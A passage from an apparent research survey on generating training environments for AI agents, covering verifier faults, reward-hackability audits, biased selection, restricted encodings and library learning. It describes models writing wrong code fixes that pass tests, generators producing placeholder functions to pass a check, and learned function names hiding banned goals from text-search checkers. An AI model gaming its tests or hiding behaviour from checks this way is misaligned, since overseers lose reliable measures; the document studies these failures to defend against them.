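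In larger worlds, the designer often has to use a strong agent as the solver, and its failures are hard to interpret. In *X-Coder* (2026), the best solution from one older model passed fewer than 20% of the tests on 13.1% of the generated programming problems. For GPT-5, the figure was 3.1%. Rejecting every problem that the older model did badly on would have thrown away many that a better solver could handle.

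*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generated 914 machine-learning research tasks, of which 555 ran from start to finish and returned a score when tested. GPT-5 failed to produce a valid solution to 72 of those 555 in up to 256 attempts each. The failures alone don't show whether the 72 tasks are broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed without cheating, lists vague instructions, a broken reference solution and an unreliable environment among the possible causes.

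Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, investigated such failures in environments for office agents, which do jobs such as paying approved invoices. Each environment comes with a verifier, the program that decides whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution that the verifier accepts. Even so, an agent with eight attempts per environment never succeeded in 1,324 of 4,662 environments (28.4%). An AI system diagnosed the causes.

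| Cause | Share of the unsolved environments |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier demanded something that neither the request nor the business rules asked for | 52% |
| The environment lacked a tool or record, or had inconsistent ones | 23% |
| The environment was sound but too hard for the agent | 25% |

Rejecting every unsolved environment would therefore have discarded about 330 that were hard but sound. Jiang and colleagues instead repaired the faulty ones, which raised the share of environments solved at least once from 71.6% to 88.3%.

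An environment with a known solution can still be unfair, because the agent may have no way to discover that solution. *Environment Duels* (2026) tested 360 instances of environments written by language models and flagged three that all nine test agents failed without a hint. Each had a winning sequence of actions, but two language models and a manual check found all three invalid. *TRACE* (2026) guards against this problem by having its checker look for the answer only in data that the agent can see.

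### Problems that are easy to verify

A designer can avoid the search by starting from a solution. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) does this in some of its 400 hand-built environments for training language models to reason. Each environment has a text template, a verifier and a program that generates problems. The Sudoku generator blanks out some cells in a complete grid, so the puzzle always has a solution. The verifier only has to check the rows, columns and boxes. It accepts any correct grid, so it doesn't penalise a model for finding a different solution from the original.

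For integration problems, the generator writes a function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the original, so the environment never has to integrate anything. In the bridge example, a generator could similarly draw a safe path first and then place the moving segments around it.

Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments and raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. They had also tried having language models build the environments, but couldn't maintain quality without human help. The main difficulties were ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators, and verifiers that couldn't handle the variety of answers. The models also often failed to find problems that are hard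 to solve but easy to verify.

### Trivial policies and reward audits

The simplest test of a reward is to run an agent that does nothing, as the Kinetix filter does. LegoEnv tests its verifiers more thoroughly. It checks that every required change registers as missing before the agent acts, and that every condition holds after the reference solution has run. It also removes steps from the solution one at a time and checks that each required change registers as missing again in at least one case, which exposes conditions that test nothing.

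A drawback of these tests is that every LegoEnv request requires at least one change. After training on successful attempts, two models became five to eight percentage points worse at declining unnecessary tool calls. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of tasks where the agent should change nothing.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the reward matches the stated task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug in real software and earns its reward by passing tests. A language model tried to write wrong fixes that would pass. Rajan ran each passing fix alongside the correct one on 6 to 12 inputs and counted the task as exploitable if any result differed. Claude Sonnet 4 found such fixes for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. A low rate may therefore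 be due more to the limits of the auditing model than to the quality of the tasks.

Some of these differences may be legitimate alternatives. Rajan also examined 873 rewarded attempts from the training data of a coding agent. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model then judged 60 of the attempts (6.9% of the total) to be wrong fixes, but no person checked its judgements.

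Repairs to a verifier can be faulty too. When a language model wrote extra tests to block wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result also rejected the correct fix. A second model checked the new tests, but when it labelled a test as blocking a wrong fix, running the test confirmed the label in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled. Running a repaired verifier on a known good solution and a known bad one is therefore much safer than relying on a model's assessment of the repair.

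People can catch problems that depend on what a task means. For *HealthAgentBench* (2026), researchers ran several agents on each proposed task and read the transcripts with help from language models. They sent a task back for redesign if an agent found an unintended shortcut or if more than one answer was reasonable.

One round of checks before training may not be enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training, even though its environments were audited in advance. Some environments leaked their answers, and others contained broken tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the verifier, the scoring rule or the surrounding software changes. It also counts a shortcut as a flaw even if no current agent uses it, since a later agent might.

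### How selection multiplies a small error

Suppose a generator proposes 10,000 environments, 20% of them bad. The checker catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Training then selects each bad environment that passes ten times as often as each good one that passes.

| Stage | Good | Bad | Share that is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
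| Admitted by the checker | 7,200 | 100 | 1.4% |
| Seen in training (relative frequency) | 7,200 | 1,000 | 12.2% |

If b bad and g good environments pass the checker, and training picks each bad one s times as often as each good one, the bad share in training is sb / (sb + g). Improving either the checker or the generator can lower this share. If half of the proposals were bad, the same checker would admit 250 bad environments and 4,500 good ones, and the bad share in training would be 36%.

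Selecting for reward could favour bad environments because a faulty reward is often easier to earn. If designers train only on successful attempts, an environment that accepts wrong solutions will supply more of the training data. Selecting for learnability could do the same, as in the earlier example of 910 admitted levels. Selecting for novelty could also favour bad environments, because a physics fault that throws the robot across the river produces behaviour unlike anything in a working level.

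Selecting problems during training also removes some bad environments. RLVE, like many training methods, discards problems on which all of the model's attempts earn the same reward. This filters out impossible problems and those that reward every answer. Bad environments are most likely to survive if they have a shortcut that works some of the time.

The factor of ten is an assumption, and Rajan's data suggest a smaller factor for coding tasks. Across 134 published entries on a coding leaderboard, the average success rate was 63.5% on the tasks that the stronger auditor could exploit and 25.7% on the rest. Keeping only successful attempts would select the exploitable tasks about 2.5 times as often as the rest, which would make the bad share in the example 3.4%. Most of this difference seems to arise because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass. Rajan found only modest evidence that weak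 tests add to the difference.

This also affects how a designer should choose a sample for human review. A random sample of 100 admitted environments has a 25% chance of containing no bad ones, but a sample weighted by how often each environment appears in training will almost certainly contain several.

### Checkers that share the generator's mistakes

A second checker that also misses 5% of bad environments would let through only 5 of the 100 that passed the first, provided the two checkers' mistakes are independent. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would let through all 100. An independent checker that also rejects 10% of good environments would reject another 720 of them.

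An environment and its checker are especially likely to share a mistake when the same model writes both. Suppose a robot has to cross a river that is 12 metres wide, but the model uses 10 metres as the width. Its reference solution moves the robot 10 metres, and its verifier tests for 10 metres. The solution passes and the robot is rewarded, even though it is still in the river.

In LegoEnv, one model writes the request, the verifier and the reference solution, so the verifier and the solution can both include a requirement that the request doesn't state. The task then passes the admission test, and the fault becomes visible only when another agent attempts the task.

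Using a different model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. In up to 28% of its comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant when the analysis treated the judges' votes as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

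A checker also needs its own tests. *Veritas* (2026) points out that a coding agent normally checks its work by running tests, but a new verifier has none. *VerifierBench* (2026) found cases where agents wrote verifiers with requirements that weren't in the task, then tested them without confirming that a valid solution passed. A designer can reduce shared mistakes by combining different kinds of evidence. For the bridge, a person could write a rule that the robot's feet must be on solid ground, and a search could look for rewarded states that break it.

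### Generators that learn to pass

Feedback from a checker can make the checker less reliable. If the generator revises each environment until it passes, or if training rewards the generator for passing, it may learn to fix only the faults that the checker can detect. If the share of bad environments that pass rose from 5% to 20% in the example above, 400 would pass instead of 100, and the share of bad environments in the training set would rise from 12.2% to 36%.

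Serapio and colleagues found that their small model, Qwen2.5-3B, often left a difficult function empty apart from a line that returned an empty list. They added a check for this and a penalty in training. Some later programs instead contained a comment that the function was too difficult, followed by a simplified version that returned the last move of the game. Blocking one kind of placeholder therefore doesn't ensure that a model writes the real function. The original model sometimes wrote these simplified versions too, so the result doesn't show that training taught the model to evade the check.

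A fixed checker can also fall behind a generator that keeps improving. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems while another part of the system judged its answers. The judge's error rate rose during training when the judge stayed fixed, but fell when it learned alongside the model. This experiment did not involve generated environments. Updating the checker also has risks, particularly if the system can edit it. A simpler precaution is to keep some checks out of the generator's feedback and use them only to measure how many bad environments get through.

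### Rejection compared with a narrower encoding

Suppose that in the example of 10,000 environments, every bad one rewards the robot for pushing another robot off the bridge, and 1,000 of the 8,000 good ones need two robots to carry a plank together. To exclude the bad ones, the designer could either use the checker or remove the second robot from the encoding.

| | Checker | Encoding without a second robot |
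| --- | --- | --- |
| Good environments kept | 7,200 | 7,000 |
| Cooperative environments kept | 900 | 0 |
| Bad environments admitted | 100 | 0 |

The totals are similar, but the narrower encoding excludes one kind of task entirely, while the checker rejects a tenth of each kind if its mistakes are evenly spread. The encoding rules out all bad environments, provided the generator can't build a second robot from other parts.

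A checker's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across kinds of level. If its solver can't time a jump between moving segments, it will reject every level that needs one. The agent will then never train on such jumps, just as if the encoding had left out moving segments, and the designer may not notice. Counting the rejections for each kind of level would reveal the problem.

Rejection also wastes computing time when most proposals fail. Jiang and colleagues combined 10,000 random sets of applications, tasks, business rules and data, and only 13 to 14% met their basic requirements for fitting together. They instead started from descriptions of real office work and made small changes to them, which is more efficient but keeps the generator closer to familiar tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) constrains the generator further by specifying the valid solutions before it builds the environment. This should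 waste fewer proposals, but it leaves less room for tasks with unplanned solutions.

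## Measuring how much generality a restriction gives up

Removing the second robot from the bridge's encoding makes every cooperative task impossible. Other restrictions keep a task possible but make its description far longer, or don't change the language but cause the generator to almost never write that kind of task. A designer who checks only what an encoding can express will miss both effects.

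### Impossible, long or rare

Suppose a bridge editor has the commands `plank(width)`, `gap(width)`, `raft(speed)` and `repeat(n, ...)`. For a given kind of bridge, let L be the number of commands in its shortest description and q the chance that the generator writes it in one attempt.

| Loss | Definition | Example of a change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | The bridge leaves the expressible set | Remove `raft` | No bridge can include a raft |
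| Long | L rises sharply | Remove `repeat` | A bridge of 200 planks and 200 gaps needs 400 commands instead of 3 |
| Rare | q falls close to zero | Show the generator only plank bridges | One proposal in 10,000 includes a raft |

At that last rate, a run of 1,000 proposals has about a 10% chance of including at least one raft, since 1 − (1 − q)^1,000 ≈ 0.095.

A restriction that makes a program longer can also make it harder to generate correctly, or rule it out entirely. If the generator gets each command right 99.5% of the time, it will write the three-command bridge correctly in 98.5% of attempts and the 400-command version in 13%. If the designer also caps files at 100 commands, the generator can't write the 400-command version at all.

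To find out what a restriction makes impossible, a designer needs a baseline to compare it with. The theoretical baseline is Clune's Darwin-complete encoding, which excludes nothing, but designers usually use unrestricted Python. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues confined to a single simulator, unrestricted Python can use others.

Length is harder to compare. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so a designer has to compare the shortest versions anyone has written. Between two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. A restricted language has no such guarantee. Soemers and colleagues point out that the rule for placing pieces in Hex takes one line in Ludii, `(play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))`, whereas many games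 need large files in GDL. The universality proofs for these languages show only that they can describe any finite game, not how long the descriptions will be.

Even in a very wide encoding, some permitted environments can be extremely rare. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one language model write training environments in Python and learn to solve them. They measured variety by dividing the Vendi score, roughly the number of completely different items that would be as varied as the actual set, by the number of environments. The result was 0.68 when the model received documents from a large collection of human text and 0.04 when it didn't, although it wrote in Python both times. On this scale, 100 environments written without the documents would be about as varied as four completely different ones.

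*RoboLab* (2026) reports a similar gap in generated tasks for simulated robots. The generator used 88% of the available objects but only 29% of the success conditions. The paper suggests that the generator favoured a few reliable conditions, which probably helped its tasks match their instructions. A designer who read only the list of available conditions would greatly overestimate how varied the tasks were.

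### A million layouts of one maze

The number of levels a generator can produce is a poor measure of generality. If a maze has 20 squares that the agent can never reach, and each can be wall or floor, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 layouts with the same solution.

Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, generated mazes of this kind. Each had 30 by 30 squares and the same path from start to finish, and only the unreachable squares varied. They first compared the mazes by compression distance:

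(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the size of level x after compression, and C(xy) is the size of both levels compressed together. If two levels take 100 bytes each, the distance is 0.1 when they take 110 together and 1 when they take 200. Most pairs of mazes scored as very different. Beukman and colleagues then had a planning program solve each maze and counted the edits needed to turn one list of moves into the other. The count was zero for every pair.

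Comparing layouts can also miss real differences. *Path of Destruction* (2022) measured how many squares differed between levels of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Moving a single target hardly changes this number, but it can produce a puzzle that takes many more steps to solve. The paper suggests that its method may have discarded many interesting levels for this reason. Two levels that look identical at the start may also pose different problems because their rules differ. In *Autoverse* (2024), a generator can change almost every aspect of how the world behaves, as well as its layout.

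Comparing solutions has its own faults. In Super Mario Bros., running right and jumping right often have the same effect, but Beukman and colleagues' measure counts them as different moves. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) adds that two solutions to a box puzzle can follow very different paths but push the boxes in the same directions.

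A definition from research on language models comes closer to what a designer needs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) treats two answers as equivalent if a user who has seen one would find the other redundant. By analogy, two levels pose the same problem if an agent that has mastered either one can already solve the other. A designer can test this directly by training one agent on each level and trying it on all the others, but 1,000 levels would require 999,000 tests, so testing a sample of pairs is more realistic.

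### What the other measures miss

A designer can list tasks and count how many the restricted system produces, but the count depends on the generator as well as the encoding. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 each tried to write environments for the robot simulator Isaac Lab in one go. Neither produced a program that ran, even for CartPole, a standard beginner's task of balancing a pole on a cart. The paper's own multi-stage system did produce working environments, so the simulator was not the obstacle. A person should therefore first try to write each task by hand in the restricted encoding. One success proves that the encoding can express the task, and the generator's success rate then shows how often it produces that task.

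Coverage of parts needs a similar check. *RoboGene* (2026) separately measures how much of its object library a generator uses and how many of the objects the generator proposes exist in the simulator. A generator could use the whole library and still propose many objects that aren't in the simulator.

Many systems measure diversity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that use them to remove near-duplicates. But two texts can differ greatly and still require the same skill. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues instead collected 40 attempts at each environment and had GPT-5 split them into abilities such as "identifying the target position", which gave 72 core abilities across 200 environments.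 *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) compares a robot-control model's internal activations in different environments. Both methods measure something closer to the agent's experience, but their results may change when the agent does. Rewarding diversity during training is also risky. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that generators learn to exploit explicit rewards for it.

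A simpler method, called expressive range analysis, is to plot levels by two properties, such as difficulty and number of obstacles, before and after the restriction. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) credits the idea to Smith and Whitehead. An empty region in the second plot shows where levels have become rare or impossible. The plots don't show changes in properties that the designer didn't choose to measure.

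Testing an agent on unseen tasks shows whether the lost variety mattered. On eight tests of maths, science, code and reasoning, Liu and colleagues' largest model averaged 58.3 after training on its own games and 53.0 after training on RLVE's fixed environments, up from 50.2 before either. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the games also adapted to the model during training. The choice of test also affects the measured gain. Training on generated software tools raised scores by 13.9 points on the test most like the generated tasks and by 3.6 on another. A designer who tests only on tasks that resemble the permitted environments will therefore underestimate the loss.

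An ablation can isolate the encoding's effect by narrowing the encoding while the generator, agent and computing budget stay fixed. For example, DiCode's goal-only version lost most of the full system's gain. An ablation also has to run long enough for differences to appear. When Wang and colleagues compared the original POET with Enhanced POET, the two performed about equally well at first, and the original fell behind only later.

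An agent can also lose a particular skill with little change in its average score. Mitsides and colleagues built new levels on randomly chosen earlier ones instead of favouring those with high learnability. The agent's mean return fell only from 48.55 to 46.44, but its success rate against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. Both versions used the same encoding, so the useful levels were still possible but had become rarer.

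### A test of ten requests

A fair test also has to include environments that the designer wants to exclude. Of the ten requests below, the designer wants six and bans four. Nobody has run this test. The answers with an asterisk are judgements based on each system's design, and the others follow from published descriptions. "Indirect" means that the encoding can express the request only by using something else to represent part of it.

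The XLand column refers to the 2021 version. The DiCode column assumes that the host enforces the interface. "Sandboxed Python" means Python running inside WebAssembly, where it can exchange observations, actions and rewards with the agents but can't reach anything else.

| Request | Designer | Kinetix | XLand | PuzzleScript | DiCode | Sandboxed Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
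| Cross a river on a moving platform | Wants | Indirect* | No* | Yes* | No* | Yes |
| Find a hidden object | Wants | No | Yes | Indirect* | Yes | Yes |
| Two agents negotiate over crates | Wants | No* | No* | No | No* | Yes* |
| Crates of the same colour attract each other | Wants | No | No | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Keep a ball in the air for ten seconds | Wants | No | Indirect* | Indirect* | No | Yes |
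| Read today's ferry time on a live web page | Wants | No | No* | No | No* | No |
| Reward for pushing a bystander into the river | Bans | Indirect* | Indirect* | Yes* | No* | Yes* |
| Reward for deceiving a bystander | Bans | No* | Indirect* | Indirect* | No* | Yes* |
| Delete the host's files | Bans | No | No* | No | No* | No |
| Send training data to an outside server | Bans | No | No* | No | No* | No |
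| **Wanted requests kept** | | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Banned requests excluded** | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Unrestricted Python would keep all six wanted requests and exclude none of the banned ones. Constrained decoding and validity checkers don't have columns because they work on top of an encoding. They can remove environments from any of these columns but can't add any.

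Some of the judgements are debatable. A Kinetix platform can swing from a hinge, but it can't follow a timetable, because only the agent controls the motors. An XLand goal can reward every step in which a ball is neither on the floor nor in a player's hands, but the agent could satisfy it by resting the ball on a cube. PuzzleScript can express the attraction between crates in one rule:

`[ Red | ... | Red ] -> [ > Red | ... | < Red ]`

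PuzzleScript can also express a simple form of deception, in which a guard walks towards any decoy that the player drops. The guard follows a fixed rule and has no beliefs, so a designer might reasonably count the deception request as excluded. There are only four banned requests, so that change would raise the share PuzzleScript excludes from 50% to 75%.

The list of requests should match the purpose of the training, as DiCode's result shows. DiCode allows only one of the wanted requests, yet it outperformed every rival method at Craftax, which was all its developers needed. Its perfect score on the banned requests also depends on how the designer words them. A request to push a bystander fails because Craftax has no bystanders. A request to harm an animal would succeed, because a level can require the agent to kill a cow.

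The table shows only which requests each encoding can express. To measure length, the designer could write each wanted request in every encoding that can express it and compare the file lengths. To measure rarity, the designer could run the generator without requests and count how often it produces something similar to each one. A moving platform might take a few lines of Python and still never appear in 10,000 proposals.

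### Whether safety costs generality one for one

Let g be the share of wanted environments that a restriction keeps, and x the share of banned ones that it excludes. If safety and generality traded off one for one, g + x would always equal 1. Rejecting environments at random gives a sum of 1 on average. For example, a checker that decides by coin toss keeps, on average, half the wanted environments and excludes half the banned ones. Rejecting everything or nothing also gives 1, so a restriction is useful to the extent that g + x exceeds 1.

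| | g | x | g + x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxed Python | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| PuzzleScript | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| DiCode | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Kinetix | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| XLand | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

These sums apply only to this list, and they count every request equally, although one banned environment might do far more harm than another. Even so, the results don't fit a one-for-one trade-off, because XLand, PuzzleScript and sandboxed Python exclude the same two banned requests but keep two, four and five of the wanted ones, respectively. The low sums for Kinetix and XLand are unsurprising, since their developers weren't trying to exclude harmful incentives.

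Isolating the program from the host gives up little generality. It rules out only one item on this list, the live web page, and the designer can recover that by having the host fetch one approved ferry page and pass its text to the program. Letting the program choose the address would be unsafe, even if it could only read pages, because it could leak training data by hiding it in the address it requests.

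Removing environments sometimes improves training. Zhu and colleagues trained models on a pool of 200 visual environments and on two subsets of 30, with the same computing budget each time. They chose one subset to cover all 72 abilities with little overlap or conflict, and drew the other at random from categories people had assigned. The figures below are relative improvements on environments the models had not trained on, averaged over two model sizes.

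| Training environments | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| All 200 | 11.7% |
| 30 chosen by ability | 43.7% |
| 30 chosen at random | 4.2% |

Removing 170 environments nearly quadrupled the improvement in one case and cut it by almost two thirds in the other, so the number removed is a poor measure of how much a restriction gives up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have received enough training, so the full pool might do better with more. They were also not trying to exclude anything harmful, so the experiment measures only the effect of narrowing the pool.

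Other restrictions have large drawbacks but exclude little unwanted content. Kinetix's fixed reward rules out every goal that depends on time but still allows a level that rewards the agent for pushing a bystander. Biagiola and colleagues banned an optional space in settings files, which cut one model's score by 97% without excluding any content.

The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a wanted environment and a banned one need the same feature. For example, negotiation and deception both require agents to exchange messages. If each negotiator earns a point for every crate it gets, bluffing can earn it more points even though deception isn't explicitly rewarded. The designer could give both agents the same reward, based on how well the final division suits them together. Neither would then gain by misleading the other in ways that lower their shared reward, but they would no longer learn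 to bargain with someone whose interests conflict with theirs.

A narrower restriction would keep competitive bargaining but limit messages to fixed forms, such as `offer(3)` for a proposed number of crates and `have(2)` for a claim about how many the agent owns. The host has access to the true number, so it could block false claims. The restriction would exclude negotiation in ordinary language, where an agent can mislead without saying anything false.

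## When the system names new combinations of existing primitives

The restrictions compared so far assume that the generator's vocabulary stays fixed, but some program-writing systems add to theirs. In library learning, a system finds fragments that recur in its programs, names them and uses the names in later programs. A bridge generator that keeps writing `plank(2), gap(1), plank(2)` might name this sequence `hop` and use one command in place of three. The designer approved `plank` and `gap` but has never seen `hop`. Under the right conditions, that approval still covers everything the generator can build, but some of the surrounding checks stop working.

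### From DreamCoder to Voyager

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to write programs from examples of what they should do, such as sorting a list. It repeats three phases:

1. Wake: The library stays fixed. The system tries programs on each task, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely, and keeps up to five that work.
2. Abstraction: The system rewrites these programs in equivalent forms and looks for shared fragments. It names a fragment if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs.
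3. Dreaming: The system assembles random programs from the library, turns them into practice problems and solves them. It trains the network on an equal mix of these problems and tasks from the wake phase.

The rewriting matters because programs can share a structure without sharing any text. For example, one program might double every number in a list, and another might subtract one from every number. Rewriting them makes it explicit that both apply an operation to each element, and DreamCoder can then name that pattern, which programmers call `map`.

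Later named combinations build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then its nth largest element, and finally to sort it. Its sorting program makes five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10^72 years. On a set of text-editing problems, the share that DreamCoder solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7% to 79.6%.

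Rewriting is slow, since even the two short list programs have about 10^14 equivalent forms. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present Stitch, which compares programs as they stand. In their example, three programs contain these calculations:

```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2
3 + 4 × (3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))
```

All three contain the pattern 3 + α × β. Stitch finds it by starting with a loose pattern, such as "3 + anything", and filling in the details. Adding detail can only reduce the number of places a pattern fits, so the total size of the matching fragments is an upper limit on what the pattern can save. Stitch drops a pattern when this limit falls below the best saving found so far. After naming the best pattern, it rewrites the programs and repeats the search. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth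 of the memory. *ReLay* (2026) uses a similar search on programs that lay out analogue circuits.

Stitch gives its functions names such as `fn_42`, which language models struggle to use. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a different system from the LILO of Foster and colleagues, has a language model write programs and Stitch compress them. Adding the numbered functions cut the average share of string-editing tasks solved from 76.1% to 53.2%. When a model wrote a name and a description for each function, the share rose to 62.9%. The full system, which also searches for programs without the language model, solved 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for the same search without a library. The gap was wider on drawing tasks (49.0% against 37.8%), although the results varied a lot across only three runs.

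*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft-playing agent that builds a library of functions without compressing anything. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for each task, such as making a stone shovel, and revises it using error messages and feedback from the game until a second copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete. The system then stores the function in the library with a description, and retrieves the five functions that seem most relevant to each new task. In a fresh world, Voyager completed each of four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of the twelve attempts.

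DreamCoder, LILO and Voyager mainly write solutions to tasks. DreamCoder's dreaming phase comes closest to generating environments, because the system creates its own practice problems from the vocabulary it has learned so far.

### Libraries that nobody reads

A library changes what a generator writes only if the generator uses it, and several early language-model systems hardly used theirs. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two that worked on mathematics. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas (small proved results to use in larger proofs), but in the published logs only one appears word for word in two solutions. TroVE learned 15 functions and reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented reuse, both systems did about as well, and TroVE often did better. The questions may have had too little in common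 for a library to help.

The same researchers ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini and found no lemma copied into a second proof. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they estimate that each attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation as a simpler method without a library. With equal computation, the simpler method did as well or better. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TroVE. A baseline without a library scored 24%, compared with the 22% originally reported for TroVE.

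Newer models do reuse what they store. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and called it often, while the much older GPT-4o built a larger one and used it less. In *SEAR* (2026), which has models write skills for simulated robots, one model imported earlier skills 660 times. But final programs imported only 16% to 21% of the skill modules available to them, and the most-used 10% of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses.

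A large library can also do harm. The review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes an experiment on tasks where every skill written for the task had helped. Expanding the set to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. A designer who keeps the library small to make it easier to inspect may therefore lose little performance, or even gain some.

### Why new names don't enlarge the expressible set

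Let L be the old language, and suppose the library defines the names d₁, d₂, …, dₖ in that order. The extended language is a definitional extension of L if the definitions meet three conditions:

- The body of each definition uses only L's commands, its own parameters and names defined earlier.
- Parameters stand for finished pieces of L, such as a number or a stretch of bridge, and never for another definition.
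- A name stands for the text of its body, so the engine treats the two alike.

The expressible set stays the same because any file in the extended language can be rewritten in L. The first round replaces every use of dₖ with its body, filling in the arguments and working from the innermost use outwards. The body of dₖ doesn't contain dₖ, so this round ends with no uses of dₖ left. It may add uses of earlier names, so the next round does the same for dₖ₋₁, then dₖ₋₂, and so on down to d₁. After k rounds, only L's commands remain. The file still describes the same environment, because each replacement substitutes exactly what the name stood for.

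Every environment in the extended language therefore has a description in L. Every file in L is also a file in the extended language, so the two languages can describe the same environments, provided that L has no limit on file size.

The third condition is easy to break. Suppose a library defines `w = random(1, 3)` and a file contains `plank(w), gap(w)`. If the engine replaces each `w` with its definition, the file becomes `plank(random(1, 3)), gap(random(1, 3))`, and the two widths vary independently. If the engine instead draws a number once and stores it, the widths always match. A language without stored values may have no way to describe a bridge with random but equal widths, in which case the stored `w` would let files describe bridges that they couldn't describe before.

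Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* gives the general theory behind this argument. Most programming languages can compute the same functions, so Felleisen compares them by whether a translation can remove a feature while leaving the rest of the program in place. The translated program must be valid and must terminate exactly when the original does. In the strictest version, a fixed template must replace the feature wherever it occurs. For example, `repeat s until e` becomes `s; while not e do s`. A library name that meets the three conditions comes with its own template, so it adds no expressive power in this sense.

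Felleisen also proves that if a new feature makes two previously interchangeable phrases behave differently, no template can replace that feature. A designer can use this as a warning test. In a bridge editor where `plank(2)` and `plank(1), plank(1)` always build the same thing, a new command that counts planks would distinguish between them, so it can't be an abbreviation. The test can't confirm that a feature is an abbreviation, because a feature can preserve all the old equivalences and still add power.

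Some repetition can't be moved into a named fragment. In one of Felleisen's examples, a program counts its transactions. If the language has assignment (the ability to change a stored value), one line inside the transaction procedure does the counting. Otherwise, the code around every call has to help keep the count. Library learning could shorten that code, but every call would still need some of it. A library full of near-identical helpers may therefore mean that the language lacks a primitive.

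### A million planks in 41 commands

Removing `repeat` from the bridge editor and capping files at 100 commands seems to limit every bridge to 100 parts. Definitions undo this limit:

```
row1  = plank(1), plank(1)
row2  = row1, row1
row3  = row2, row2
...
row20 = row19, row19
```

Each definition doubles the last, so `row20` stands for 2^20 = 1,048,576 planks. The 20 definition bodies contain 40 commands, and using `row20` once brings the total to 41. Ten more definitions would give over a billion planks and leave the file well under the cap. The cap still excludes large bridges with little repetition, such as a million planks of unrelated widths.

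Checks that search for forbidden text also become less reliable. In the PuzzleScript example, the legend hid a bystander behind the name `Pushable`, and a learned function can hide a whole goal. If the designer's checker looks for `at(bystander, water)`, a library that defines `f7(x) = at(x, water)` lets the generator write `f7(bystander)` instead. This can happen without any intent to evade the checker, because a compression algorithm names whatever code recurs.

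Better names don't solve the problem, because a model can misdescribe what a function does. When Grand and colleagues had a model document LILO's drawing functions, some of the descriptions were unclear or wrong. One said that the sides of a shape doubled in length, although the length stayed the same. A reviewer who trusted a name such as `clear_path` could miss that the function pushes a bystander aside.

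A type rule is more reliable than a text search if the checker infers the type of each new name from its body. If `at` doesn't accept a bystander, `f7` can't accept one either. The rule would fail if the generator could declare for itself that `f7` accepts any object.

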